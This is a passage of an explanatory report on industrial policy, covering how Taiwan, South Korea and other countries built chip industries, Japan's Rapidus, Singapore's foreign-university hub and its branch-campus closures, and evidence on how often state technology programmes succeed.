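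Japanese companies' share of world chip sales fell from 50.3 per cent in 1988 to 10.0 per cent in 2019, according to a Taiwanese news report, *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). It attributes the decline to the rise of specialised design and manufacturing companies and to a 1986 trade agreement with the United States. Under threat of tariffs, Japan had agreed to limit its chip exports and buy more foreign chips. The agreement kept prices up, and Bown and Wang argue that this helped newcomers enter the market at a profit. TSMC opened in 1987, so Taiwan's timing was partly lucky.

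When South Korea made semiconductors a priority in its plan for 1977 to 1981, its income per person was $459, about the same as Guatemala's. Unlike Taiwan, it had large conglomerates, so the government worked through Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar. It gave some of them subsidised credit, protected the home market and paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. It also used its control of telephone contracts to persuade suppliers such as Ericsson to share their switching technology.

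The Korean companies concentrated on memory chips, which store data. These are more standardised than processors, so a company can make one product in huge volumes and keep improving its yield. The Korean companies developed the technology with help from foreign firms, forming 22 alliances with them between 1983 and 1985 and also buying companies in the United States. Micron, an American memory maker, licensed technology to Samsung in the early 1980s, but in 1992 Micron sought tariffs on Korean memory chips.

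Japanese firms had seen this risk and shared much less with the Koreans. Foreign technology was not available to every government that wanted it. All three countries benefited from American firms that were willing to sell, and American antitrust policy also made technology easier to obtain. As US allies during the Cold War, they had political support that China lacked.

The American industry also developed with government help, though it didn't have to import its basic technology. The US military bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits produced in 1965, and it required its contractors to share what they learned.

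### Programmes that stalled or failed

The Philippines shows how little a country can gain from hosting foreign chip companies. It began assembling chips at about the same time as Taiwan, and for a while it had more independent assembly firms than any other country. Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Philips all had operations there. The country still assembles and tests chips, but it has no wafer fab and imports most of its wafers from Taiwan. Its semiconductor exports were worth about $27 billion in 2023, compared with Taiwan's $231 billion.

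Depante and Dedase attribute the difference to four policy areas: public research, coordination within government, industrial clusters and technical education. Philippine research institutes had small budgets and often did research that local companies could not use. Taiwan's institutes bought technology and taught firms to apply it. Taiwan also put its science park next to two engineering universities, while the first Philippine export zone was in a mountainous area far from the capital.

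Taiwan's government screened foreign investment proposals for the technology they would bring and expected foreign companies to help local suppliers improve. The Philippine government mainly wanted investment and jobs. It got both, but the foreign plants had few links to local firms.

The Philippines considered building a fab. In 1982 President Ferdinand Marcos declared semiconductors a "vital industry", and one company obtained loans from a state agency for a plant but used the money to buy shares in an existing assembly firm. Proposals in the 1990s did not lead to a fab either.

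Training engineers wouldn't have been enough, because many of them left. More than half of the 320 scientists who came home under a government programme in the early 2010s went abroad again. There were too few advanced companies to employ them.

It is hard to know which of the four policies mattered most, because Taiwan differed from the Philippines in all of them. But the comparison does rule out some simpler explanations. The Philippines was also an American ally, started early, and hosted some of the same companies, yet none of this led to a deal like the one between ITRI and RCA.

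In 1987, the year TSMC was founded, a Singaporean state-owned group set up the contract chipmaker Chartered Semiconductor with American companies as partners. Chartered became one of the world's largest contract chipmakers, but it was always much smaller than TSMC and often lost money. In 2009 Singapore's state investment company agreed to sell it to an Abu Dhabi fund, which merged it into GlobalFoundries. Singapore kept the factories and many of the jobs, so the programme helped build a manufacturing hub but not a lasting national company. Singapore's drug industry ended up in a similar position.

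India's state-owned Semiconductor Complex Limited also licensed its processes from abroad, and began production in Mohali in 1984. A fire wrecked the plant in 1989, and it took years to restart while other chipmakers moved on to newer technology. The fire was bad luck, but having only one fab made the setback worse because engineers had nowhere else to stay in practice. The government transferred the plant to the space department in 2006.

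One of China's most notorious chip failures was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC). The company started in 2017 and announced plans to spend 128 billion yuan, nearly $20 billion, on advanced chip plants. Its founders had no track record in the industry, but they won the support of a district government and hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC. HSMC soon ran short of money and used an imported lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on wafers, as security for a bank loan. It closed in 2021 without reaching commercial production.

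Wuhan's officials backed HSMC, a company that had never made a chip. It had a famous expert and some of the right equipment, but no working process and no experienced organisation around him. Taiwan's government spent $10 million and saw a pilot factory produce chips before it committed to anything larger.

### How much is experience worth?

Newcomers struggle to catch up in chipmaking partly because costs fall with practice. Engineers adjust the equipment, find the causes of defects and get more working chips from each wafer. Economists usually describe this learning-by-doing with a simple formula:

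unit cost = cost of the first unit × N^(−b)

N is the producer's cumulative output, and b determines how quickly costs fall. For the memory chips whose unit cost fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. A rival with one eighth of the leader's cumulative output then has about 1.95 times the leader's unit cost (8^0.32).

The formula assumes that companies learn only from their own output. Goldberg and colleagues tested whether they also learn from one another, using 17,089 responses to an industry survey from 2004 to 2019. In it, fabless companies reported the price they paid for wafers and the country where the fab was located. The sample covers about a fifth of the wafers that fabless companies bought worldwide and excludes memory chips.

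The survey gives prices but not costs, so the economists built a model of demand and competition to estimate what each wafer had cost to make. In the model, costs depend on a chipmaker's total experience:

experience = 1 + own output + 0.18 × own output of other technologies + 0.14 × foreign output of the same technology

All quantities are cumulative, and "own output" means output of the technology in question. The model treats each country as a single chipmaker because the survey doesn't name the factories. The weights of 0.18 and 0.14 are estimates. A chipmaker learns about one seventh as much from a wafer made abroad as from one of its own, but the rest of the world often makes more than seven times as many wafers, so the chipmaker can learn more in total from foreign production than from its own.

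| Sources of learning in the model | Fall in cost when experience doubles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also own output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

The estimate rises because of how prices moved. Taiwan and Japan usually introduced a technology at a high price and then lowered the price quickly. Later entrants such as China started at a lower price, which then fell more slowly. That slow decline would suggest the latecomers learned very little if companies learned only from their own work. But if companies also learn from others, the low starting price makes sense, because the latecomers had already absorbed some of the leaders' experience.

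Learning from a leader can cut a newcomer's costs substantially. Suppose a leader has made 800,000 wafers of one technology, a rival has made 100,000, and neither makes anything else. At the 22 per cent learning rate, the rival's costs would be about 2.1 times the leader's if it learned only from its own output, but about 1.6 times if it also learned from the leader at the estimated rate.

Subsidies could also explain the low starting prices, if governments supported new plants until they became competitive. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that the same pattern appeared in every country that entered late, not just in China. They also can't tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs, or customers and equipment makers may have carried lessons from one factory to another. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sells lithography machines to rival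 chipmakers, so an improvement it makes while working with TSMC can benefit its other customers.

These spillovers weaken one argument for subsidies, because a government that pays its own companies to learn also helps their foreign competitors. They also strengthen the case for good relations with foreign firms, which can refuse to share what they know.

The economists also reviewed the industry's history and found no country outside the United States that had built a domestic chip industry without substantial foreign technology. This pattern is a serious warning for any country that plans to do everything itself, though it rests on fairly few cases and cannot prove that doing so is impossible. Foreign technology is also not enough on its own, as India's early fab shows.

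### What happens when China loses access?

China has supported chipmaking since the 1960s and tried to bring in foreign partners from the 1980s, but it had less success than its neighbours. Goldberg and colleagues favour an explanation from the political scientist John Minnich, who argues that China had too little bargaining power until the 2010s. China mostly used chips in goods for export, so foreign companies had little reason to trade their technology for access to its home market.

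A lack of government money is a less convincing explanation for China's weaker results. In the model, unexplained costs in China were 6.3 per cent lower than in Taiwan, a gap the economists interpret as a rough measure of production subsidies. The gaps for Japan and South Korea were slightly larger, at 6.8 and 6.6 per cent. These estimates don't capture every kind of support, and Chinese subsidies are particularly hard to measure. Still, China had similar policies to its successful neighbours but got worse results, as one would expect if access to foreign technology mattered a great deal.

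China's position improved as its market grew. In 2014 the central government launched a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, which Goldberg and colleagues value at $47 billion. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands had already stopped ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

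China has made progress anyway. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. (The "7-nanometre" label refers to a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) SMIC used older machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for defects. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

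Export controls have not stopped China, but these successes still relied on foreign technology and expertise. SMIC's older machines were largely foreign, and the EUV team relied on people who had learned their skills at ASML. A better test of China's self-sufficiency would be whether it can make advanced chips in large numbers, at a competitive cost, with its own equipment.

The controls could also help China in the long run. Chinese chipmakers used to have little reason to buy from inexperienced local toolmakers when they could order better machines from abroad. Now they have to buy locally, which gives the toolmakers practice. Whether this makes up for the lost access depends on how much of the necessary knowledge the toolmakers can work out themselves.

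### The new plants in America, Japan and India

The United States is now importing chipmaking skills too. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support manufacturing, partly because so much of the world's supply came from Taiwan. Before its first Arizona plant opened, TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to train in Taiwan, much as ITRI had sent its engineers to RCA. The plant was making 4-nanometre chips by early 2025.

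Intel, the largest American chipmaker, has had more trouble. In early 2025 it delayed the opening of its first Ohio plant to 2030 or 2031, about five years later than planned, and it later cancelled a subsidised plant in Magdeburg, Germany. In August 2025 the US government went beyond grants for new factories and became a part-owner of Intel, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in return for grants it had promised but not yet paid.

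Japan is trying two approaches. In one, it helped pay for a plant in Kumamoto that TSMC controls, with Sony and other Japanese companies as minority shareholders. The plant started volume production at the end of 2024. It makes older kinds of chips that TSMC already knew how to make and that Japan's car and electronics companies use in large numbers.

The other approach is Rapidus, a company that eight Japanese firms founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido with technology licensed from IBM. The government has given it about ¥2.35 trillion in research subsidies and decided to buy ¥250 billion of its shares. The industry ministry wants to invest another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). That would bring the total to about ¥3 trillion. Rapidus hasn't started commercial production yet.

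Rapidus has delayed mass production of its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later, according to Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*. It had planned to start mass-producing both these and standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, and it still plans to start the standard chips then. The company says customers have become more demanding, which has slowed work on the design kit they need for the AI chips.

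Rapidus also shows signs of manufacturing trouble. It made its first working 2-nanometre transistors in 2025, but *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that the company was having difficulty combining them into memory cells. Every advanced processor needs these cells, so this problem is more basic than a late design kit. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that, as of July, Rapidus also had no customer committed to buying in volume.

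Rapidus has a foreign licence, as ITRI did, but it is starting with the most advanced chips that anyone makes, whereas ITRI began with old technology and a simple product. TSMC was already producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple in the summer of 2026 and gains experience with every wafer. Rapidus can learn from IBM and from its equipment suppliers, so it does not have to repeat all of TSMC's work. But it needs customers to produce chips for before it can learn much from its own production.

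The company hopes to attract smaller firms that want chips quickly and would like an alternative to Taiwan. There may be enough of these firms to keep a factory busy. If there aren't, Japan's government will have to decide how long to fund the company while it gains the experience that its competitors get by making chips for paying customers.

India has returned to chipmaking with a more modest plan. In 2021 it announced about $10 billion for chip and display plants, along with $7.5 billion for related electronics schemes. One of the largest early proposals was a joint venture between the Indian mining group Vedanta and Taiwan's Foxconn. Neither had made advanced chips, and the venture collapsed in 2023 after they struggled to find a chipmaker that would provide the technology.

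The government then approved a fab in Gujarat by the Indian conglomerate Tata, with the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip as its technology partner. The plant will make older types of chips, 28 nanometres and above. Most of the ten projects India had approved by August 2025 were for packaging and testing, which is also how Taiwan and the Philippines began. India could follow either country. Much will depend on how many Indian engineers learn to run Powerchip's process, and whether they can find work at other chip companies in India.

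## Why did education hubs fall short of their targets?

In 2002, Singapore's trade ministry proposed attracting foreign universities and their students, as the country was already doing with foreign drug companies. The plan, called the Global Schoolhouse, aimed for 150,000 foreign students by 2015, about three times as many as the country had at the time. The number of foreign students rose to 97,000 in 2008 and then fell.

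Tan, in *Singapore's "Global Schoolhouse" Aspirations* (2016), traces the country's plan for an education hub to 1996, when the prime minister wanted the two local universities to model themselves on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two years later the Economic Development Board (EDB) set out to attract at least ten leading foreign universities within a decade. It met that target, as Gribble and McBurnie counted 15 in *Problems within Singapore's Global Schoolhouse* (2007).

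Singapore's 2002 plan was to attract 100,000 more foreign students, most of whom would attend new private universities. Elite foreign universities would mostly do research and postgraduate teaching, and the three public universities would continue to educate most Singaporeans. Davie (2014), a correspondent for The Straits Times, reports that the government expected 22,000 new jobs and growth in education from 3 to 5 per cent of GDP.

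Trade minister George Yeo was vaguer when he launched the programme, speaking of "100,000 or 150,000" foreign students (*Speech by George Yeo, Minister for Trade and Industry*, 2003). Singapore later came within 3,000 of the lower figure.

### How many students did Singapore attract?

Lim Hng Kiang, the next trade minister, reported in *Minister Lim Hng Kiang's written reply to Parliament Questions on EDB's Global Schoolhouse initiative* (2012) that Singapore had about 84,000 foreign students with student passes. That was about 34,000 more than the starting figure of 50,000, or 34 per cent of the promised increase.

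Even this probably overstates the result, because the target was for students paying full fees. The pass holders included foreigners with government subsidies at public universities, and 32 per cent of all pass holders had not yet reached tertiary education. About 40,000 were at private institutions, where foreign students get no subsidy, according to *Full-fee paying international students* (2018) by Singapore's Ministry of Education. It is unclear how many of the other 44,000 paid full fees. The starting figure of 50,000 was also mixed. Davie reports that about 30,000 of those students were at local schools, the public universities and institutions such as the French business school INSEAD.

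The two most recent figures in the table come from The Business Times' *Covid and border curbs hit enrolments at private schools* (2021). The last figure reflects the pandemic, but numbers had been falling for a decade before it.

| Date | Foreign students | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | about 50,000 | Davie |
| 2006 | about 80,000 | Gribble and McBurnie |
| 2008 | 97,000 | Tan |
| July 2012 | about 84,000 | Lim |
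| 2014 | 75,000 | Tan |
| April 2020 | 68,200 | The Business Times |
| August 2021 | about 59,000 | The Business Times |

Education made up 3.2 per cent of Singapore's GDP at the end of 2011, but sources differ on the starting point. Davie gives 3 per cent for 2002, which would mean that Singapore had achieved a tenth of the promised gain, while George Yeo's figure of 3.6 per cent for 2003 would make it a decline. A share of GDP is also a hard target in a fast-growing economy, because education has to grow faster than the rest of the economy to raise its share.

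The same member of parliament asked how many jobs the programme had created. Lim replied that education employed 86,000 people, but that number includes every schoolteacher in the country.

### Why did the numbers stop growing?

The plan relied on private schools, which the government barely regulated at first. According to Gribble and McBurnie, in 2007 one scheme covered fees and insurance against a school's failure and another covered management, but neither checked academic standards. Some schools were frauds and closed without warning, leaving students with no refund or qualification. Parliament did not pass a law to regulate private schools until 2009, seven years after the programme began.

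By 2012 the law had helped halve the number of private schools. But their foreign enrolment had fallen by only about 11 per cent, or 5,000 students, to 40,000, so most of the schools that closed must have been small, or their students moved to other schools. Foreign enrolment at all schools fell by 13,000 between 2008 and 2012. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period, but the clean-up probably explains less than half of the total decline.

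Immigration was a bigger political problem. Public universities admitted only about the top quarter of school leavers, and some Singaporeans resented losing places to foreigners, many of them on scholarships. The universities had to keep foreign students below 20 per cent of enrolment. Tan reports that the ruling party gave in to public pressure and tightened immigration. *Is Singapore turning against internationalisation?* (Packer, 2025) reports that foreigners made up about 10 per cent of the public universities' undergraduate intake in both 2018 and 2025. In 2019 the education minister said that spending on scholarships and tuition grants for foreign students had fallen by about half in ten years.

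The government also wanted both fees from foreign students and talented graduates who would stay, but it was hard to get both from the same person. A spokesperson for one public university said, "we don't want your money—we want your brains." Packer's figures for a business degree at the National University of Singapore (NUS) show the cost of getting graduates to stay. A foreigner from outside Southeast Asia pays S$33,050 a year without a subsidy and S$22,100 with one, and anyone who takes the subsidy must work in Singapore for three years afterwards. A subsidised student may be just what the economy needs but doesn't count towards a target for full-fee students.

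Tighter immigration rules may have put off fee-paying students too, since some of them hoped to find work in Singapore. In a 2014 survey by the bank HSBC, foreign students were increasingly worried about job prospects and the cost of living.

Lim announced in 2012 that the programme would emphasise quality and relevance to the economy instead of student numbers or GDP share. The EDB had been moving this way since 2009, with company training centres for Unilever and Sony and specialised degrees in fields such as aerospace engineering. This may well have been a better use of the EDB's money. But the government dropped its target three years before the deadline, when it was far behind, and Lim gave no new figure for judging the revised programme.

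### Who bears the loss when a branch campus fails?

Famous foreign universities attracted most of the publicity but few of the students. In June 2007, seven of them had their own premises in Singapore, with about 1,000 students in total, according to *Minister Lim's Reply to Parliament Questions on UNSW* (Lim, 2007). Many more people studied for foreign degrees at local private schools that taught under agreements with universities abroad.

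A branch campus must pay for staff, buildings and administration before it has many students. If these cost $20 million a year and each student brings in $20,000 more than they cost to teach, the campus needs 1,000 students to break even, and with 500 it loses $10 million a year. Most new campuses start below their break-even point, so someone has to cover several years of losses. The host government usually provides land, loans or grants, and the parent university adds some money. Both hope the university's name will attract enough students, but Gribble and McBurnie warn that it will probably attract fewer abroad than at home.

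A parent university can close a loss-making branch campus because its main operations are elsewhere. Closing the branch ends the losses, and the university keeps its name, its right to award degrees and its home campus. The host government's main protection is to attach conditions to its funding.

The University of New South Wales (UNSW), in Sydney, was supposed to provide the large private university that the 2002 plan needed. In 2005 it accepted the EDB's support on the understanding that it would eventually enrol 10,000 to 15,000 students, up to 70 per cent of them foreign. Even if it had met these targets, UNSW would have supplied only about a tenth of the additional foreign students, and not until 2020.

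UNSW's new vice-chancellor, who took over in 2006, thought the EDB's support was inadequate. The EDB increased it in return for a promise of close to 5,000 students within ten years. About 150 students enrolled for the first semester, in March 2007, half the 300 UNSW had planned for. The university then proposed about 2,000 students in ten years and could not promise a permanent campus. The EDB refused to support this plan, but it offered UNSW two more years to decide about the campus and would not have reclaimed its money if UNSW had met interim targets. UNSW chose to close after one semester.

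UNSW had spent A$17.5 million, not counting redundancy pay and other exit costs. The EDB had provided S$15 million in loans and S$17.3 million in grants, all of it repayable because UNSW had missed its targets. A bank guaranteed the loans, but UNSW and the EDB were still negotiating over the grants in July 2007. Of the 143 students, 116 decided to continue in Sydney.

Lim told parliament that investors know their business better than the government does. Yet UNSW had studied the campus's viability for a year and a half, and its enrolment forecast for the first semester was still twice the actual number. The EDB was right to attach conditions to its support, but these only let it recover the money and could not secure a large private university for Singapore.

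Johns Hopkins University opened a biomedical research and teaching centre in Singapore in 1998, and the government paid more than $50 million towards it. In 2006 Singapore's research agency, A\*STAR, decided to close the centre, which had 60 staff. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2006) reported that the centre had missed eight of its 13 performance targets. The centre was supposed to have at least eight doctoral students but had none. Johns Hopkins had also agreed to bring 12 senior scientists with international reputations but, by A\*STAR's count, had brought one.

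Inside Higher Ed also reported that a Johns Hopkins spokesman blamed Singapore for not meeting its obligations, so A\*STAR's account is not neutral. But the problem it describes is common. A government that pays for a famous university's name hopes to attract the researchers who made it famous, and they have good reasons to stay home. One American academic pointed out that leading researchers have little time and that Singapore is a very long flight away.

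New York University (NYU) put more money into its Singapore campus than the government did. It opened Tisch School of the Arts Asia in 2007 to teach master's degrees in film and related subjects, and spent more than S$20 million of its own money on the school over the next four years. The EDB provided S$11.68 million in loans and S$5.3 million in grants (Lim, 2013, *Minister Lim Hng Kiang's Written Reply to Parliament Question on Tisch School*). Revenue was lower than expected, and a stronger Singapore dollar and a construction boom raised costs. The two sides considered raising donations or adding an undergraduate programme, but found neither workable (Lim, 2013, *Written Reply on the Closure of New York University Tisch Asia*). NYU kept the school open until 2015 so that its students could finish.

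### The campuses that lasted, and one that Singapore absorbed

INSEAD has had a campus in Singapore since 2000. Its MBA students and executives pay high fees, so it can probably cover its costs with far fewer students than UNSW needed. But high fees can't fully explain why it has stayed. The University of Chicago's business school opened a Singapore campus the same year and taught similar people, yet in 2013 it decided to move its executive programme to Hong Kong to be closer to China.

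James Cook University, from Queensland, received less attention but enrolled more students. It opened in Singapore in 2003 and had roughly 3,500 students by 2021, about 70 per cent of them foreign. The head of the campus told Packer that the university had always planned to stay and had grown "very carefully and gradually". Slow growth limits the losses in any one year, but it does little to help a government that wants 100,000 more students in 13 years.

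Yale and NUS established Yale-NUS College in 2011. NUS awarded the degrees, so the college was not strictly a branch campus. Each student cost more than twice as much to educate as a humanities or science student elsewhere at NUS. The college missed its goal of raising over S$300 million, which matching government money and investment returns would have increased to an endowment of about S$1 billion. In July 2021 NUS told Yale that it wanted to merge the college with one of its own programmes. The last class graduated in June 2025, according to QS Insights Magazine.

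*Merger of the Yale-NUS College and NUS' University Scholars Programme* (Singapore Ministry of Education, 2021) calls cost an important consideration but not the main reason for the merger. The ministry wanted a larger, cheaper college that built on what NUS had learned from Yale, and it promised that no staff would lose their jobs. Students lost a full liberal arts programme, but Singapore kept more from this partnership than from those with UNSW or Tisch because a local university had helped run it from the start. Taiwan's chip engineers had benefited in a similar way from working in RCA's factories.

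### Do other hubs pay for their campuses differently?

Qatar avoids the problem of too few fee-paying students by covering the cost itself. The state-backed Qatar Foundation owns Education City, a campus outside Doha with eight institutions and more than 4,000 students, according to Times Higher Education's *'Anxiety and resilience' at Qatar's Education City amid airstrikes* (2026). Texas A&M University has taught engineering there for over two decades. Estimates of the foundation's payments to the university range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion, according to *Ripple Effects of TAMU's Qatar Closure* (2024).

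In 2024 Texas A&M's governing board decided to close the university's Qatar campus. A Miami research institute had published two reports alleging that the partnership put sensitive nuclear research at risk. The Qatar Foundation rejected the allegations, according to fDi Intelligence's *Education FDI is the next victim of geopolitics*. *6 Takeaways From International Branch Campus Boom* (Lane, Kinser and Borgos, 2026) attributes the closure partly to political concern in the United States and describes the branch as "profitable". A host can cover all of a university's costs and still lose it because of politics in the university's home country. The closure is gradual, and in October 2026 The Peninsula's *Texas A&M at Qatar names Al-Hababi Alumnus of the Year* still called the university a Qatar Foundation partner.

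The war between Iran, the United States and Israel disrupted the Gulf campuses in 2026. *GCC Student Mobility Interest* (Umar, 2026) reports that nearly all the American campuses taught online for the rest of the spring semester, while two local universities, Qatar University and Lusail University, soon returned to normal teaching. The American campuses had more reason for caution because Iran was targeting US bases in the region. Lane told The PIE News' *How could the Middle East conflict affect TNE?* (2026) that university officials would laugh nervously when he warned them that war could break out.

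When a Canadian college stopped operating in Qatar in 2022, Qatar kept the branch campus open as the University of Doha for Science and Technology. Wilkins (2023), in *International Branch Campuses*, suggests that more governments may eventually nationalise branches in this way. They would then need to attract students without the foreign name.

In Dubai, campuses depend much more on fees, and private investors own some of them. Dubai Media Office counted 37 branch campuses in July 2025 and hopes that ten times as many people will visit the city to study by 2033. Fees can support a large campus. The investment company Amanat Holdings owns all of Middlesex University Dubai, which by 2023 had the highest enrolment of any private university in the city. But investors also close campuses that don't attract enough students. Dubai Investments shut both of its branches after low enrolment and difficulty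 with accreditation.

Malaysia and Singapore each have 16 branch campuses, according to Times Higher Education's *US, UK and Russia drive growth of branch campuses worldwide* (2025). Kinser, who helps run the database behind that count, thinks both countries may be close to saturation. Malaysia was an early host, and a University of Nottingham team was in Kuala Lumpur setting up a campus in 2000. Countries that started later, such as India, now compete for the same universities and students.

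South Korea's Incheon Global Campus, near Seoul, also had a published target of 10,000 students and ten foreign universities by 2025. It had 4,225 students in 2024 and has five universities, according to Times Higher Education's *'Mismatched ambitions'* (2026). In August 2026 Stanford announced that it would close its research centre there after five years and more than 17 billion won (about £9 million) of public money. A historian at Yonsei University said the city had wanted jobs and technology that Korea could use, while Stanford wanted to protect its intellectual property and judge success by its own standards. Singapore had a similar disagreement with Johns Hopkins twenty years earlier.

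### How often do branch campuses close?

Most branch campuses that have opened are still open. The Cross-Border Education Research Team (C-BERT) knows of 387 that are open and 73 that have closed, according to Times Higher Education's *What lies behind the success* (2026). That is a closure rate of about 16 per cent. Wilkins puts the failure rate at 10 to 15 per cent and points out that new international businesses in general fail more often.

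These percentages make branch campuses look safer than they are. Many campuses are only a few years old and have had little time to fail. Closures are also easier to miss than openings, because universities publicize new campuses but often close them quietly. Researchers also disagree on how many campuses are open. When C-BERT counted 333, another group counted 487. C-BERT requires the foreign university to own at least part of the campus, and a strict reading of that rule would exclude Middlesex University Dubai.

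Following a fixed group of campuses over time is more informative. Seven foreign universities had their own premises in Singapore in June 2007. By the end of 2013, at least three of them (43 per cent) had closed or decided to leave: NYU's Tisch school, Chicago's business school and the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which taught hotel management. The seven exclude UNSW and Johns Hopkins, which had just left. Seven is a small group, and Singapore attracted unusually ambitious projects, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.

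But closures were not the main reason Singapore missed its target, because the campuses that closed never had many students. Other universities also took their place. C-BERT counted 16 branch campuses in Singapore in 2025, more than twice the seven that Lim listed in 2007, although the two lists may use different definitions. The number of foreign students in Singapore fell over roughly the same period.

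## How often do state technology programmes succeed?

State technology programmes are even harder to count than branch campuses. In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) report that the New Industrial Policy Observatory, a database of government support for industry, lists more than 52,000 interventions in 75 countries since 2009. The database doesn't record how well they worked. There is also no obvious unit to count. Juhász and colleagues point out that in the Global Trade Alert, another such database, a subsidy to one firm and a restructuring of China's whole shipbuilding industry can each count as one policy.

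Adding up case studies doesn't help much in estimating the success rate, because they tend to leave out programmes that quietly closed. Suppose governments launch 100 programmes and 20 succeed. If researchers write up 15 of the successes but only 10 of the 80 failures, a reader finds 15 successes in 25 cases, or 60 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Supporters and opponents of industrial policy also choose cases that suit their argument. Juhász and colleagues observe that supporters cite Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while opponents cite Concorde, the Franco-British supersonic airliner, and Malaysia's Proton car.

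The answer also depends on how success is measured. China's shipbuilding subsidies helped to build a large industry but produced far less profit than they cost. China built less than 10 per cent of the world's ships around 2000 and more than 50 per cent by 2023. Three economists estimate that the government spent 550 billion yuan on shipbuilding subsidies between 2006 and 2013, according to *Wins and Losses*, a review of Chinese industrial policy by the American think tank CSIS. The subsidies made China's market share grow faster than it otherwise would have, but three-quarters of that growth came from Japanese and South Korean yards. For every 100 yuan spent, the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders rose by only 18 yuan.

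### Fifty years of American programmes, graded

*Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020*, by Hufbauer and Jung, is the closest thing to a scorecard. They graded 18 American episodes, divided into trade measures, subsidies to specific firms, and public and private research programmes. They graded each one on whether the industry became competitive, whether jobs were saved or created at a reasonable cost, and whether government help advanced the technology. They considered the cost reasonable if each job cost no more per year than the average wage. To summarise the results, they turned the grades into numbers, from 4.5 for an A+ and 4 for an A down to 1 for a D.

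Steel received three Ds, for reasons quoted on the Conversable Economist blog. The industry exported about 8 per cent of its output in both 1970 and 2019, and steelmakers wanted protection as much as ever. The tariffs of President Trump's first term cost steel users about $900,000 a year for each job saved, in an industry where the average wage was $59,000. The main technical advance, small mills that make steel from scrap, did not come from protection.

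Research programmes had by far the best record, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ranked first. DARPA gives scientists and engineers broad guidance and lets them award grants to promising, risky projects without political interference. Private companies then turn the successful projects into products. Subsidies to a single firm had inconsistent results. Hufbauer and Jung argue that this is because a government that backs only one firm shuts out solutions that other firms might have tried. In an interview, *Making US Industrial Policy Effective*, they contrast single-firm subsidies with Operation Warp Speed, which paid several rival companies to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

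Part of DARPA's lead may come from comparing a portfolio of projects with single bets. If one project in ten returns 20 times its cost and the rest return nothing, the portfolio doubles its money even though 90 per cent of its projects fail. A loan to one company has no other projects to offset a loss. The US Department of Energy lost money on its loan to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, but it also lent to Tesla when the carmaker might have failed. One loan failed and the other succeeded, but together they might count as a good programme.

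The scoring also gives a programme with an A for technology and two Ds the same average, 2, as one with three Cs, although a government might strongly prefer one of them. The grades are judgements about 18 chosen episodes, with no comparison group to show what would have happened anyway. About half the episodes passed the test on job costs, but Hufbauer and Jung warn that their calculations leave out jobs lost in other industries and that some of the new jobs would otherwise have gone to another state. Their ranking is useful evidence for choosing research over import protection, but it doesn't give the odds that a new programme will succeed.

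### Why a good subsidy can look like a bad one

Early statistical studies compared industries within a country and usually found that those with more government support performed worse. This was true even in Japan and South Korea. Economists often took it as evidence that industrial policy failed, but Juhász and colleagues show with a simple model that the pattern proves nothing either way:

performance = A × (1 − θ × (1 − s)) − cost of the subsidy

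A is how well an industry would do if markets worked perfectly, θ is the size of the market failure holding it back, from 0 to 1, and s is the share of that failure the subsidy corrects. The cost rises faster as the subsidy grows, so even an ideal government would not correct the whole failure. If A is 10 and the cost is 5s², the best subsidy equals θ.

| Industry | Market failure (θ) | Best subsidy (s) | Performance without subsidy | Performance with subsidy |
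|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly held back | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Badly held back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The industry that received three times the subsidy performs much worse than the other, even though the subsidy helped it more. A corrupt government that paid its friends and weakened their industries would produce the same pattern of higher subsidies and worse performance.

To avoid this problem, economists look for events that changed an industry's support or protection for reasons unrelated to its prospects. For example, Napoleon's blockade of British trade protected cotton spinners in some French regions much more than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept their advantage after the blockade ended. This is good evidence that temporary protection can start an industry, but no official chose those regions, so it doesn't show how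 well governments choose what to protect. They might choose worse than a blockade does because lobbyists press them, or better because they choose more carefully.

### What did Korea's heavy-industry drive achieve?

South Korea provides a better test because its government chose the industries deliberately, but outside events largely decided when the policy began and ended. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) studies the country's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979. In 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry and feared an attack from the North, so President Park Chung-hee set out to build up six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The policy ended after Park's assassination in 1979.

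The main tool was cheap credit. Subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates about 5 percentage points below the benchmark, made up half of all domestic lending. The chosen industries also got tax breaks and could import equipment and materials almost duty-free.

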